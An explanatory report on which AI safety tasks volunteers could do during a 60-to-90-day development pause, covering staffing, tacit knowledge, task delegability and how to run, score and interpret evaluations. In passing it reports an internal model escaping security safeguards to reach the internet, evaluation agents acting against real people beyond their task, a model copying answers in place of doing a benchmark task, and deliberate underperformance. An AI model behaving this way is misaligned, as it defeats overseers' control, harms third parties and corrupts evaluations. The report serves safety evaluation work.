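# Which AI safety tasks newcomers can do at short notice

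## Why the question arises and what the work consists of

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether someone misuses them or they act in ways their developers did not intend. People in the field test AI models (the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude), look for ways to make them fail, design better training methods, guard the computers that hold them and write rules for their use. Roughly 1,100 people did this work full time in 2025. An emergency, or a pause in AI development, could require many more within weeks. In such a surge (a rapid, temporary increase in staff), most of the extra people would be newcomers, meaning capable people from other fields who have not worked on AI safety.

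Suppose a developer or a government has about two months and a hundred volunteers. The volunteers include good software engineers, a few biologists and doctors, some lawyers and former civil servants, and perhaps five people who have done safety work. Someone has to decide what the volunteers do on the first day, who checks their work, and which experienced staff set aside their own tasks to help.

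On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a legal waiting period of about this length. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day version. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security work is not far enough along by then, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards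 and reached the internet without permission. Delays of several weeks therefore already occur, though so far companies have adopted them voluntarily.

A waiting period may delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put Amodei's proposal into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. If these estimates are roughly right, much of the value of a wait depends on what people do during it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly argues that the purpose of slowing down in general is to let risk prevention keep up, and that developers must use the extra time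 wisely. The proposed wait would also recur with each big new model, so people who learned the work during one wait could be useful in the next. This is one reason to consider a reserve pool of people who have been identified, checked and trained in advance.

Sixty days contain about 43 working days, and ninety contain about 64. The key factor for each volunteer is ramp-up time, the time from their first day until their work is worth more than the help they need from experts. A volunteer who needs six weeks to reach that point has about two and a half weeks left in the shorter window. One who needs ten weeks doesn't reach it before the shorter window ends, so the experts would have done better without them.

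Nolan reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that several of its most senior capabilities leads are among them. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei credited partly to the delay. The staff moves are good evidence that a developer can redirect a hundred people quickly, but much weaker evidence about outsiders, since the people Anthropic moved already knew its models, its code and one another.

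### How many people do the work now

A few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The later figure is based on a September 2025 count of about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The compiler searched for organisations that work on AI safety, visited their websites, and added up estimates of how many people each had working on it full time.

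That method can miss university researchers who work on safety without using the label, and it can count staff at broad institutes who mostly study something else. At the Center for Human-Compatible AI, one member counted about 18 technical workers where the list had 10. At the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25, a staff member guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. The figure is probably best read as somewhat over a thousand people at organisations known for safety work, with the true number of contributors higher.

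The 2025 headcount is also out of date. Technical staff numbers had grown by about 21% a year since 2010. At that rate there would be 750 to 800 now, but Anthropic's transfers alone are enough to make that extrapolation unreliable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of what the field had published about its hiring, found no reasonably reliable headcount for 2026. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimated safety staffing at the AI companies in March and suggested that those people might fit on one transatlantic flight. On any of these figures, the hundred volunteers would be a large addition, equal to about a tenth of the 2025 field and far more than a tenth of any single organisation's safety staff.

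### From training to release

A large language model begins as a huge set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns input text into output text. In pretraining, the developer's software has the model predict the next fragment of text throughout an enormous collection of passages, and adjusts the weights to make the right fragment slightly more likely. After weeks or months on many thousands of chips, the model can continue almost any text and has picked up a great deal of knowledge, but it does not yet follow instructions reliably. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. Then they test the model, let their own staff use it (internal deployment) and, if the results satisfy them, release it to the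 public with filters that block dangerous requests. In practice, these stages overlap and repeat, since testing starts before training ends and a model may go back for more post-training several times.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and it mostly concerns the training stages. For example, a researcher who suspects that rewarding a model for passing tests also teaches it to cheat on them might train several small models in different ways to find out. In post-training, people provide feedback data by writing sample answers, ranking a model's outputs or labeling them as harmful or harmless, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to fit. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model as it produces its output, so it needs a model that is at least partly trained.

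An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a fixed set of virology questions with a marking scheme, or a simulated office in which the model has a chance to break the rules. Red-teaming is less scripted. Testers try to make the system fail or cause harm so that developers can fix the fault. The two overlap in practice. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes a group that does a good deal of measurement, stress-testing models to find the full extent of their abilities and supplying evidence on cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Both kinds of testing can begin during training, and they matter most just before internal deployment and again before release.

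Engineering and security work is needed at every stage of the sequence. Engineers write the software that runs ten thousand test questions overnight and records the answers correctly. Security staff protect the model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Near release, engineers also build and maintain misuse classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests. Constantin reports that Anthropic has held back the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improve.

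Policy work determines what must happen between one stage and the next, and who may check. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they start developing a new model or deploy one internally. A government agency or a licensed third party would audit the companies, simulated cyberattacks would test how well they protect model weights, and independent auditors would have access similar to that of employees. A government that passed such a law in a hurry would need a surge of people to do this work, whether or not it had planned for one.

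Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, ties the risk of losing control of a model to how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. Two months is enough time to improve some of these more than others. The proposed 60-to-90-day wait would come after pretraining. Extra people could still test the model, try to break it, produce data for another round of post-training, strengthen its safeguards and tighten security around it, but new alignment research, even if begun in the first week, would most likely help only a later model, if any. Anthropic's current delay falls before pretraining, so nobody can test the next model yet, but there is time to change how the company will train it and to secure the systems that will hold it.

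### Who the newcomers would be

Machine-learning engineers are the newcomers closest to the existing field. They know how to train a model and how to tell a broken experiment from a sound one with disappointing results. The main thing they lack is familiarity with the safety questions. CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million job postings for AI development roles in the United States since 2010. This isn't a count of people, since one person may fill several postings over a career, but the pool is clearly many times larger than the number of people who work on safety.

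Other software and security staff may never have trained a model, but they can build testing systems and look for vulnerabilities in a network. Employers want them. Zurek cites an analysis in which AI companies asked for information-security skills in nearly half of their positions on one specialist job board.

Specialists such as biologists and clinicians can judge the content of a model's answers, which neither group of engineers can do. A virologist can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work, and an experienced doctor can spot an answer that sounds sensible but would injure the patient. Policy professionals know how an agency drafts a rule and who has to sign it. Their usefulness at short notice depends on their eligibility, because many government posts, as Zurek notes, require a certain citizenship, a security clearance or residence in a particular city. The remaining volunteers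 are generalists (project managers, recruiters, finance and operations staff), who would probably arrange accounts, contracts and desks for the others.

Existing entry programmes already sort people in roughly this way. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, an intensive course for technical people moving into policy, and an Anthropic residency for established technical leaders that lasts from six weeks to six months. Only the shortest residencies would fit inside a 60-day wait. 80,000 Hours quotes an estimate of about 2,000 training places for researchers in 2026 and 300 for everyone else, so the supply of half-prepared people is skewed towards researchers even before any surge.

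### Knowledge that is hard to hand over

Even an excellent virologist or network engineer can be stuck on the first day of AI safety work, because part of what they need is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work beside others and cannot fully write down. Zurek gives an example from fieldbuilding, the job of recruiting and training people for AI safety. Someone who advises donors on which organisations to support needs a sense of which groups do useful work, and Zurek thinks people can't bring that sense from another field or get it from reading groups.

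Model-specific knowledge is knowledge of how one AI model, its training or its developer's internal systems behave. For example, an engineer who helped train a model may remember that it began refusing harmless chemistry questions after one batch of data was added. When a tester later reports that the model "can't do chemistry", the engineer knows within a minute that the model was refusing the questions, not failing at them. A newcomer could spend a week working that out. Most tacit knowledge is hard to put into words, but a fact like this fits in a sentence, and newcomers could learn it if someone wrote it down and the company were willing to show it to outsiders.

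The staff Anthropic moved had plenty of model-specific knowledge but perhaps less of safety researchers' tacit knowledge. The hundred volunteers would have little of either and would need to learn it from the busiest people. Fred Brooks, who managed development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, observed that adding people to a late software project can delay it further, because those who understand the project must stop to teach the newcomers and everyone then has more colleagues to coordinate with.

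Experienced people have little attention to spare even without a surge. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical people, and its hiring managers were giving more weight to autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and the ability to implement. A volunteer who needs close supervision fits those priorities poorly, especially in an emergency, when supervisors have the least time.

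## How to judge whether a newcomer can do a task

How much supervision a volunteer needs depends on the task at least as much as on the volunteer. The same software engineer might be useful by the first afternoon on one task and still be a drain on the team a month into another. Five questions help to tell such tasks apart before anyone starts:

1. Can someone specify the task in writing?
2. Can someone else check the result cheaply?
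3. How much model-specific knowledge does it need?
4. What access does it need?
5. What does an undetected error cost?

A delegable task is one that someone can specify in writing and whose result someone else can check with little effort. An expert-directed task needs an experienced person's judgement throughout, because nobody can fully write down the goal or how to check the result. Many tasks fall between the two. Even a delegable task can be unsuitable for a newcomer if they can't get the necessary access or if a missed mistake would be disastrous.

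The questions overlap with a longer list in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind. It describes eleven characteristics of a task that matter when handing it over, mainly to AI agents, including how easily someone can verify the result, how much background the task requires, and whether anyone can undo its effects (as with drafting an email, but not sending it). Here reversibility is part of how much harm an error would do, since mistakes that people can undo usually do less.

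### What written instructions leave out

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that nobody he had spoken to had built one from written sources alone, even with internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser.

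One of the missing details was the length of a wire. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

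Instructions can also be stricter than the task requires. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. Elsewhere, one group filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates and another used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins also heard twice about people who had tried and failed to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser. That is a reason, in a surge, to have someone who has done a task write the instructions for it.

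Collins acknowledged that his case suited his argument unusually well, because the technique was new and involved physical apparatus. Safety work mostly involves software, which people can copy exactly. An engineer could in principle give a newcomer the same code, questions and settings, but in practice people leave things out. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran one small open model through three widely used testing packages, with nominally the same settings, on published benchmarks (standard tests with a scoring method). On two of the benchmarks, the highest and lowest scores were about 22 points apart. The packages were measuring different things. One compared the probabilities the model assigned to each full answer, while another compared the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D.

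Anyone who knew about that difference could have explained it in a sentence. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes five types of know-how that are harder to pass on. Experts may conceal a trick, or have no room for it in a journal article. They may not realise that the other person needs to be told something, while the other person doesn't know what to ask. They can show some things but not describe them, such as how much grease to put on a silk thread. Some habits matter without anyone having noticed. People also use some abilities, such as speaking their own language grammatically, without knowing how. Written instructions can cover concealed tricks and unasked questions once somebody brings them up, but passing on the other three types mostly requires working side by side.

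An easy way to find out how much the draft instructions leave out is to give them to someone who has never done the task and watch where they get stuck. Watching is better than waiting for questions because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, experienced people may wrongly assume that a junior colleague knows something, and the junior colleague may be reluctant to speak up.

The silk thread comes from an experiment that measures how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing. A Moscow group had reported its results about twenty years before anyone in the West repeated them. A Glasgow group did so in 1999, after working beside a Moscow colleague who would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed a disappointing result. The Glasgow group thought that the main thing they had learned was patience. Collins recommends that scientists report how many attempts a result took. It would also help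 to include the number of attempts in the instructions for a safety task. A newcomer who doesn't know that a test run usually fails three times before it works may give up after the first failure, or interrupt someone.

### How much explaining a task takes

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple model of the effort that goes into directing someone else's work. It is about people who direct AI agents, so applying it to newcomers is an analogy, but the parts carry over well. A task consists of E small decisions. A share of them, n, are novel, meaning that the worker can't reliably guess what the person in charge would want. That person's total effort, H, is then:

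H = (n + v + c + d) × E

Here v, c and d are the effort per decision of verifying the work, correcting it, and dividing the task into pieces to hand over, respectively. The term n is the effort of explaining, which takes one unit per novel decision.

In Liang's simulations, verifying a decision typically takes 0.05 units of effort and correcting a mistake takes 2. The agent gets 95% of routine decisions right but only 30% of novel ones. Directing the work takes about 0.38 units per decision when a tenth of the decisions are novel, and 1.99 when four-fifths are, which is roughly twice the effort of doing the work oneself. The two options take equal effort when about 37% of the decisions are novel. Liang chose the inputs rather than measuring them, so real teams shouldn't treat 37% as a threshold. The breakdown of effort is more useful. When four-fifths of the decisions are novel, the person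 in charge spends more effort on correcting mistakes (1.14 units per decision) than on explaining (0.8).

A good automatic check reduces the help workers need, because they can find and fix many of their own mistakes. But someone still has to explain some of the mistakes. For example, a programmer who sees a test fail knows that the code is wrong, but may not know how to fix it.

Unlike Liang's agents, people learn during a task. Liang notes that if the novel share fell in inverse proportion to time, the effort of explaining would grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. In that ideal case, a newcomer who needed an explanation for the first decision would need only seven or eight explanations in the first thousand decisions. Real learning is less smooth, but it still favours long runs of similar work over a new assignment every day.

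### Checking the result

It was easy to tell whether a TEA laser was working, since the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins also studied early detectors of gravitational waves, and he told Physics Today that he couldn't tell whether those were working, because scientists were still arguing about whether they should be detecting anything. Safety tasks range between these extremes in how easy it is to tell whether the work has succeeded.

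Checking someone's work can take more effort than doing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research with AI agents, gives the example of a 200-line script. A reviewer has to reconstruct the script's logic before judging it, whereas the person who writes it already understands it. This is probably too pessimistic about some code, because a reviewer can run a script on data with a known answer without reading every line. The paper is more convincing when it warns that tired reviewers approve work that looks plausible, so the errors they miss are rarely the obvious ones.

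*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if experts can verify the result and reliably agree on it, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't explain how they know. The dangerous tasks to delegate are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because even careful reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the people whose work they review, so the errors go unnoticed.

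The main example is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that a new model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. Researchers can't test this directly by putting the model where it could do serious harm, so they have to judge how much weight to give indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and how to combine pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Ten reassuring papers may be little stronger as evidence than one if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Later experiments expose such mistakes in many sciences, but in alignment people may discover them only after a developer has deployed a dangerous model.

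Bowkis and colleagues focus on AI agents, but accept that human research also contains undetected errors. Some of their reasons for expecting agents to do worse, such as training that rewards work for looking right to reviewers, apply much less to people. Others seem likely to apply to a surge of newcomers. A hundred volunteers can produce more work than a handful of experts can read carefully, and if the volunteers all learned from the same two-day course, they will probably share its blind spots.

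The harm an undetected error could do matters most where checks are poor. In an invented example, a newcomer gets a task wrong 20% of the time and a check misses one error in twenty, so 1% of the results contain an undetected error. An expert who gets the task wrong only 5% of the time, but whose work nobody checks, leaves undetected errors in 5%. A newcomer with a good check can therefore be safer than an expert without one, but when no good check exists, the expert's lower error rate is the only protection.

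### Knowledge of the model and access to it

A quick way to estimate how much model-specific knowledge a task needs is to ask whether the same person could do it equally well next week on another company's model. Someone who marks answers to chemistry questions could, but someone working out why one model started refusing those questions probably couldn't.

A newcomer who has the skills for a task may still lack the access it requires. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can send the model requests and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the model, including the ability to train it further.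 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for material such as training data, source code and logs.

Deeper access brings more risk. Even next-word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its design, and a dishonest tester could use a version that never refuses to plan a cyberattack. Companies can limit the danger by using temporary accounts and showing each person only what their role requires. But Charnock and colleagues note that the staff who know how to set up these safeguards may not have time, and that outside testers often get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A volunteer who waited three days for an account would lose most of the working time in such a week.

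### Six tasks scored

The table below scores six tasks on each question, from 0 (little obstacle to a newcomer) to 2 (a large obstacle). The scores are rough illustrations and don't come from a published source. Someone who knows one of these tasks well might reasonably score it differently.

| Task | Difficulty of specifying | Difficulty of checking | Model-specific knowledge | Access | Cost of an undetected error | Total |
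|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a published benchmark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Drafting an incident-reporting rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Building a monitoring dashboard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Probing a model's biology knowledge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Explaining an unfamiliar internal feature | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Deciding whether test results justify release | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

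Rerunning a benchmark on a public model gets a 0 for specification because a colleague can write down every setting, which must include the software around the model. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark with one set of surrounding software and 55.4% with another. Checking gets a 1 because a single repeat proves little. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of the same 95 tasks in the same configuration, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The average of ten runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. An AI model marked those tasks and generated new marking criteria each time, so scores on tests with fixed answers should vary less.

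An incident-reporting rule sets out which accidents developers must report to a government, and how soon. A former civil servant can draft one without working on a model. A lawyer can check the wording, but officials may not learn whether the rule covers the right incidents until it is in use. They can usually amend it if it doesn't.

A monitoring dashboard shows staff what a model is doing, such as how often filters have flagged its outputs. A web developer can build one from a short description, and a colleague can test it by entering fake incidents and checking that they appear. Access to live logs accounts for half of the task's total of 4. With made-up logs, the developer could start work while the company was still checking their background.

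Probing a model's biology knowledge means finding out, for example, whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus. The tester can start from written questions but has to follow up on the answers. An undetected error gets a 2 because the developer may believe the model is harmless and release it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a team that finds no risk hasn't shown that the risk is low, and that the team's members, instructions and tools can all affect what it finds.

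An internal feature is a pattern in a model's activity that researchers hope corresponds to one concept, such as legal language. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits the activity into many simpler parts. A newcomer could read twenty passages that activate a feature and write a plausible label within minutes. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count that as weak evidence in their paper *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. Stronger evidence would come from testing whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new text, including near misses chosen to reveal errors in the label.

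Even good scores on standard measures may not help much with checking. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted parts of the program to random values and still got an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained versions. Checking therefore gets a 2. The access score would fall to 0 for a model whose weights are public, so these models are good for practice.

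Deciding on release gets a 2 on every question. It involves the kind of overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe, usually under a deadline.

### Where a single total misleads

Two tasks with the same total may not be equally suitable for a newcomer. Access accounts for 2 of the dashboard's 4 points, and a background check and an account would solve that part. Another task might total 4 only because nobody can check it reliably and an undetected error would be disastrous. No newcomer should do that task alone, however good the instructions are.

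The totals also don't account for newcomers who know things the safety team doesn't. A virologist who has never worked with AI may be the best person for much of the work of probing biology knowledge, even though that task's score of 6 seems to put it beyond most newcomers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of multiple-choice questions, written with specialists at Gryphon Scientific, about knowledge that people get only from others in the field or from trying a laboratory procedure themselves. Experts' consensus answers were right 80% of the time, while an individual PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. If even a strong biologist working alone missed more than a third of the questions, a software engineer on a safety team would have little basis for judging a model's answers to them.

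In virology, the safety team are the newcomers. The virologist lacks knowledge of the model, but an engineer can often supply it. How hard the work is to check also depends on who is available. Bowkis and colleagues note that some tasks are easy for a specialist to supervise and hard for anyone else. A second virologist could review a set of answers fairly quickly, but ten more engineers would help very little.

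It is more useful to score the separate tasks on someone's list for the week than to score their job title. Liang observes that most jobs combine routine work with novel work, and easily checked results with ones that need human judgement. An evaluation engineer might rerun a benchmark, repair a dashboard, and then decide whether a sudden drop in a model's score is a fault in the test or a sign that the model is deliberately underperforming. A newcomer could take over the benchmark runs within days but might need months to learn to make that last decision. A single research project can be just as mixed, and so can a task that looks clear-cut. Someone running automated red-teaming, for example, still has to choose which behaviours to look for and decide what an odd transcript means.

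## Running established evaluations

Rerunning a published benchmark had the lowest total of the six tasks, and it is probably the first safety work that a surge could offer software engineers. Before the run, someone has to choose the test, install the software and decide what tools and instructions the model gets. Afterwards, someone has to score the answers, read the records of what the model did and work out how uncertain the result is. A newcomer who can program could do much of this in the first week, but almost every step includes a decision that needs an experienced evaluator.

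A common tool for running evaluations is Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, has replaced its in-house system with Inspect. An Inspect evaluation has three parts (*BenchMarker*, 2026): the task, which holds the questions and correct answers; the solver, which is the system that attempts them (usually a model with some tools); and the scorer, which marks the attempts. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 120 ready-made evaluations.

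*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical run from start to finish. To measure how good several models were at hacking, the researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional-level security competitions. In each puzzle, the model has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each model made 400 attempts, ten at each puzzle.

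### Choosing and installing the test

According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, its maintainers prefer tests that other researchers have used, that are still difficult for the best models, and that have published results for at least one leading model, so that new runs can be compared with old ones. A newcomer could check twenty candidates against these criteria in a day or two. It is harder to decide whether a test measures the danger that someone is worried about. Cybench, for example, tests whether a model can find flags in small, self-contained problems, and judging what success implies about an attack on a hospital's network takes experience of both hacking and testing.

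Installation is ordinary software work and should take a programmer a day or so. The programmer downloads the collection, connects it to a model provider and runs the first ten questions with a command, preferably on a cheap model. An unreleased model takes longer. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its staff must set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the connection to the model. For a model with public weights, they have to find a company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of the private test questions.

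Volunteers have done a harder version of this job, rebuilding published tests in Inspect from the papers that describe them. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers worked in five-week groups, with one technical manager for every five to ten engineers. After a week of onboarding, each volunteer wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed before coding began. Volunteers also checked each other's work in pairs. The finished version had to give results within 5% of the published ones. Larger gaps were fairly common because researchers often leave settings out of their papers, and somebody had to investigate each one.

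Five weeks is more than half of a 60-day wait, so a surge should mostly use existing tests. Their quality varies. Inspect Evals has accepted no new code since 8 May 2026, because its maintainers could not keep up the quality of so many tests in one package. Contributors now keep a test in their own repository and add it to a register. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the checks on these tests as fairly minimal, so a newcomer who picks one shouldn't assume that anybody has tested it thoroughly.

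### Tools, instructions and the run

In the Cybench run, the models worked inside an isolated computer with hacking software installed. They could type commands, run programs and use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's full ability through choices like these elicitation. With too little elicitation, a model gets a low score on something it can do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%.

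METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR moved the same tasks from its old system to Inspect, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, probably in part because the surrounding software changed.

METR makes these choices on a small set of practice tasks and then runs the model on a separate, larger set. If staff adjusted the tools until the model did well on the larger set, the score would partly reflect their adjustments. A newcomer can go through the failures on the practice tasks and list those where a tool broke. An experienced evaluator has to decide when the model has had a fair chance.

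The full run is six attempts at each task, or roughly 1,000 attempts. In theory this takes about a day, but the whole process takes METR at least one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks or a task needs fixing and the staff have to restart. Restarting failed runs is suitable work for a new engineer, and a few extra people could cover nights and weekends.

Some evaluations are too dangerous for a newcomer to run alone. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By October it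 could resume most of its evaluation work. Multiple-choice evaluations don't carry this risk, so they are a better place to start.

### Scoring

Errors in a scoring program can go unnoticed for years. The well-known test τ-Bench Airline has a model act as a customer service agent who must follow the airline's policy while a simulated customer makes requests. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the answer marked as correct broke the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. Without the faulty tasks, the share of tasks that the average model completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Removing any tasks that most models fail would produce some of that rise, so the individual faults are better evidence of problems with the test than the rise is.

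The researchers began with tasks that almost every model failed, especially those that better models failed more often. A newcomer could find such tasks with a spreadsheet and then compare each answer with the written policy. Someone with more experience should confirm the faults before anyone changes a score.

Errors can also raise scores. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun the code from a scientific paper and report the results. One task asked for the labels of two lines on a finished graph. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) found that a model had copied the labels from the plotting script without running the experiment. Elsewhere in the benchmark, a model that described a blue line as "light blue" got no credit.

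### Reading the transcripts

The Cybench scores were lower than expected, so Dubois and colleagues read the transcripts of some failed attempts. A transcript is the full record of an attempt, including the model's messages, its commands and their output. The models had often refused a step as too dangerous or stopped halfway. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that these models were poor hackers, even though some had made little effort. A criminal who found a way around the refusals might get much more capable help than the scores suggested.

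To measure how often models refused, the researchers first searched the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", which found a few cases but missed many. They then defined four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, and had an AI model sort the transcripts. The model chose the right category for 99% of the transcripts that a researcher had labelled by hand. While checking its answers, the researchers noticed that some of the tested models gave up after claiming that the puzzle was unsolvable, so they widened one of the definitions to include this.

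Newcomers can read transcripts from the first day if someone tells them which ones to choose. Dubois and colleagues recommend a mix of passes and failures, attempts that ran out of time or tokens, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. They also suggest checking for models that failed an easy task but solved a harder one. For a first look at a long transcript, reading the beginning and end is often enough.

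Knowing what counts as a fault is harder. In CORE-Bench, some software is missing on purpose because installing it is part of the test. Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners to look for faults in transcripts, and these repeatedly flagged the missing software as a mistake. A newcomer would probably do the same. The scanners' performance also varied widely with the type of fault. One based on GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the cases in which a model could have guessed the answer, but only 25% of those with an ambiguous answer format. The five human reviewers who supplied the labels for comparison also found some cases hard to judge.

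### Reporting the uncertainty

Suppose a model fails 20 of 200 independent tasks, or 10%. If p is the share of failures and n is the number of tasks, then:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 0.021

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.021 ≈ 0.042

The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the failure rate on tasks of this kind is plausibly between 6% and 14%. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks.

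The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often aren't. METR (2026) describes about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families of similar tasks. In the worst case, a model would pass or fail all the tasks in a family together. Then 200 tasks in 80 equal families would give only as much information as 80 independent tasks, and the margin would be 6.6 points. Counting repeated attempts as separate tasks is a similar mistake. A newcomer who ran each of the 200 tasks six times might enter 1,200 in the formula and report a margin of 1.7 points. The extra attempts show how consistent the model is on those tasks, but little about how it would do on others.

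Comparing two models requires a different calculation. Suppose a second model fails 15% of the same 200 tasks. If an analyst treats the two results as unrelated, the margin on the 5-point difference is 6.5 points, so the models might be equally good. Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing the models task by task instead. If the second model failed the same 20 tasks as the first and ten more, this method gives a margin of about 3 points, and the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

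Transcript reviewers can use similar arithmetic. If a reviewer spots 80% of faults and 5% of transcripts contain one, the chance of finding no faults in 75 transcripts is 0.96^75, or just under 5%. A reviewer who finds none in 75 transcripts can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5% have one. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a scanner that catches half of the faults would need about 120 transcripts.

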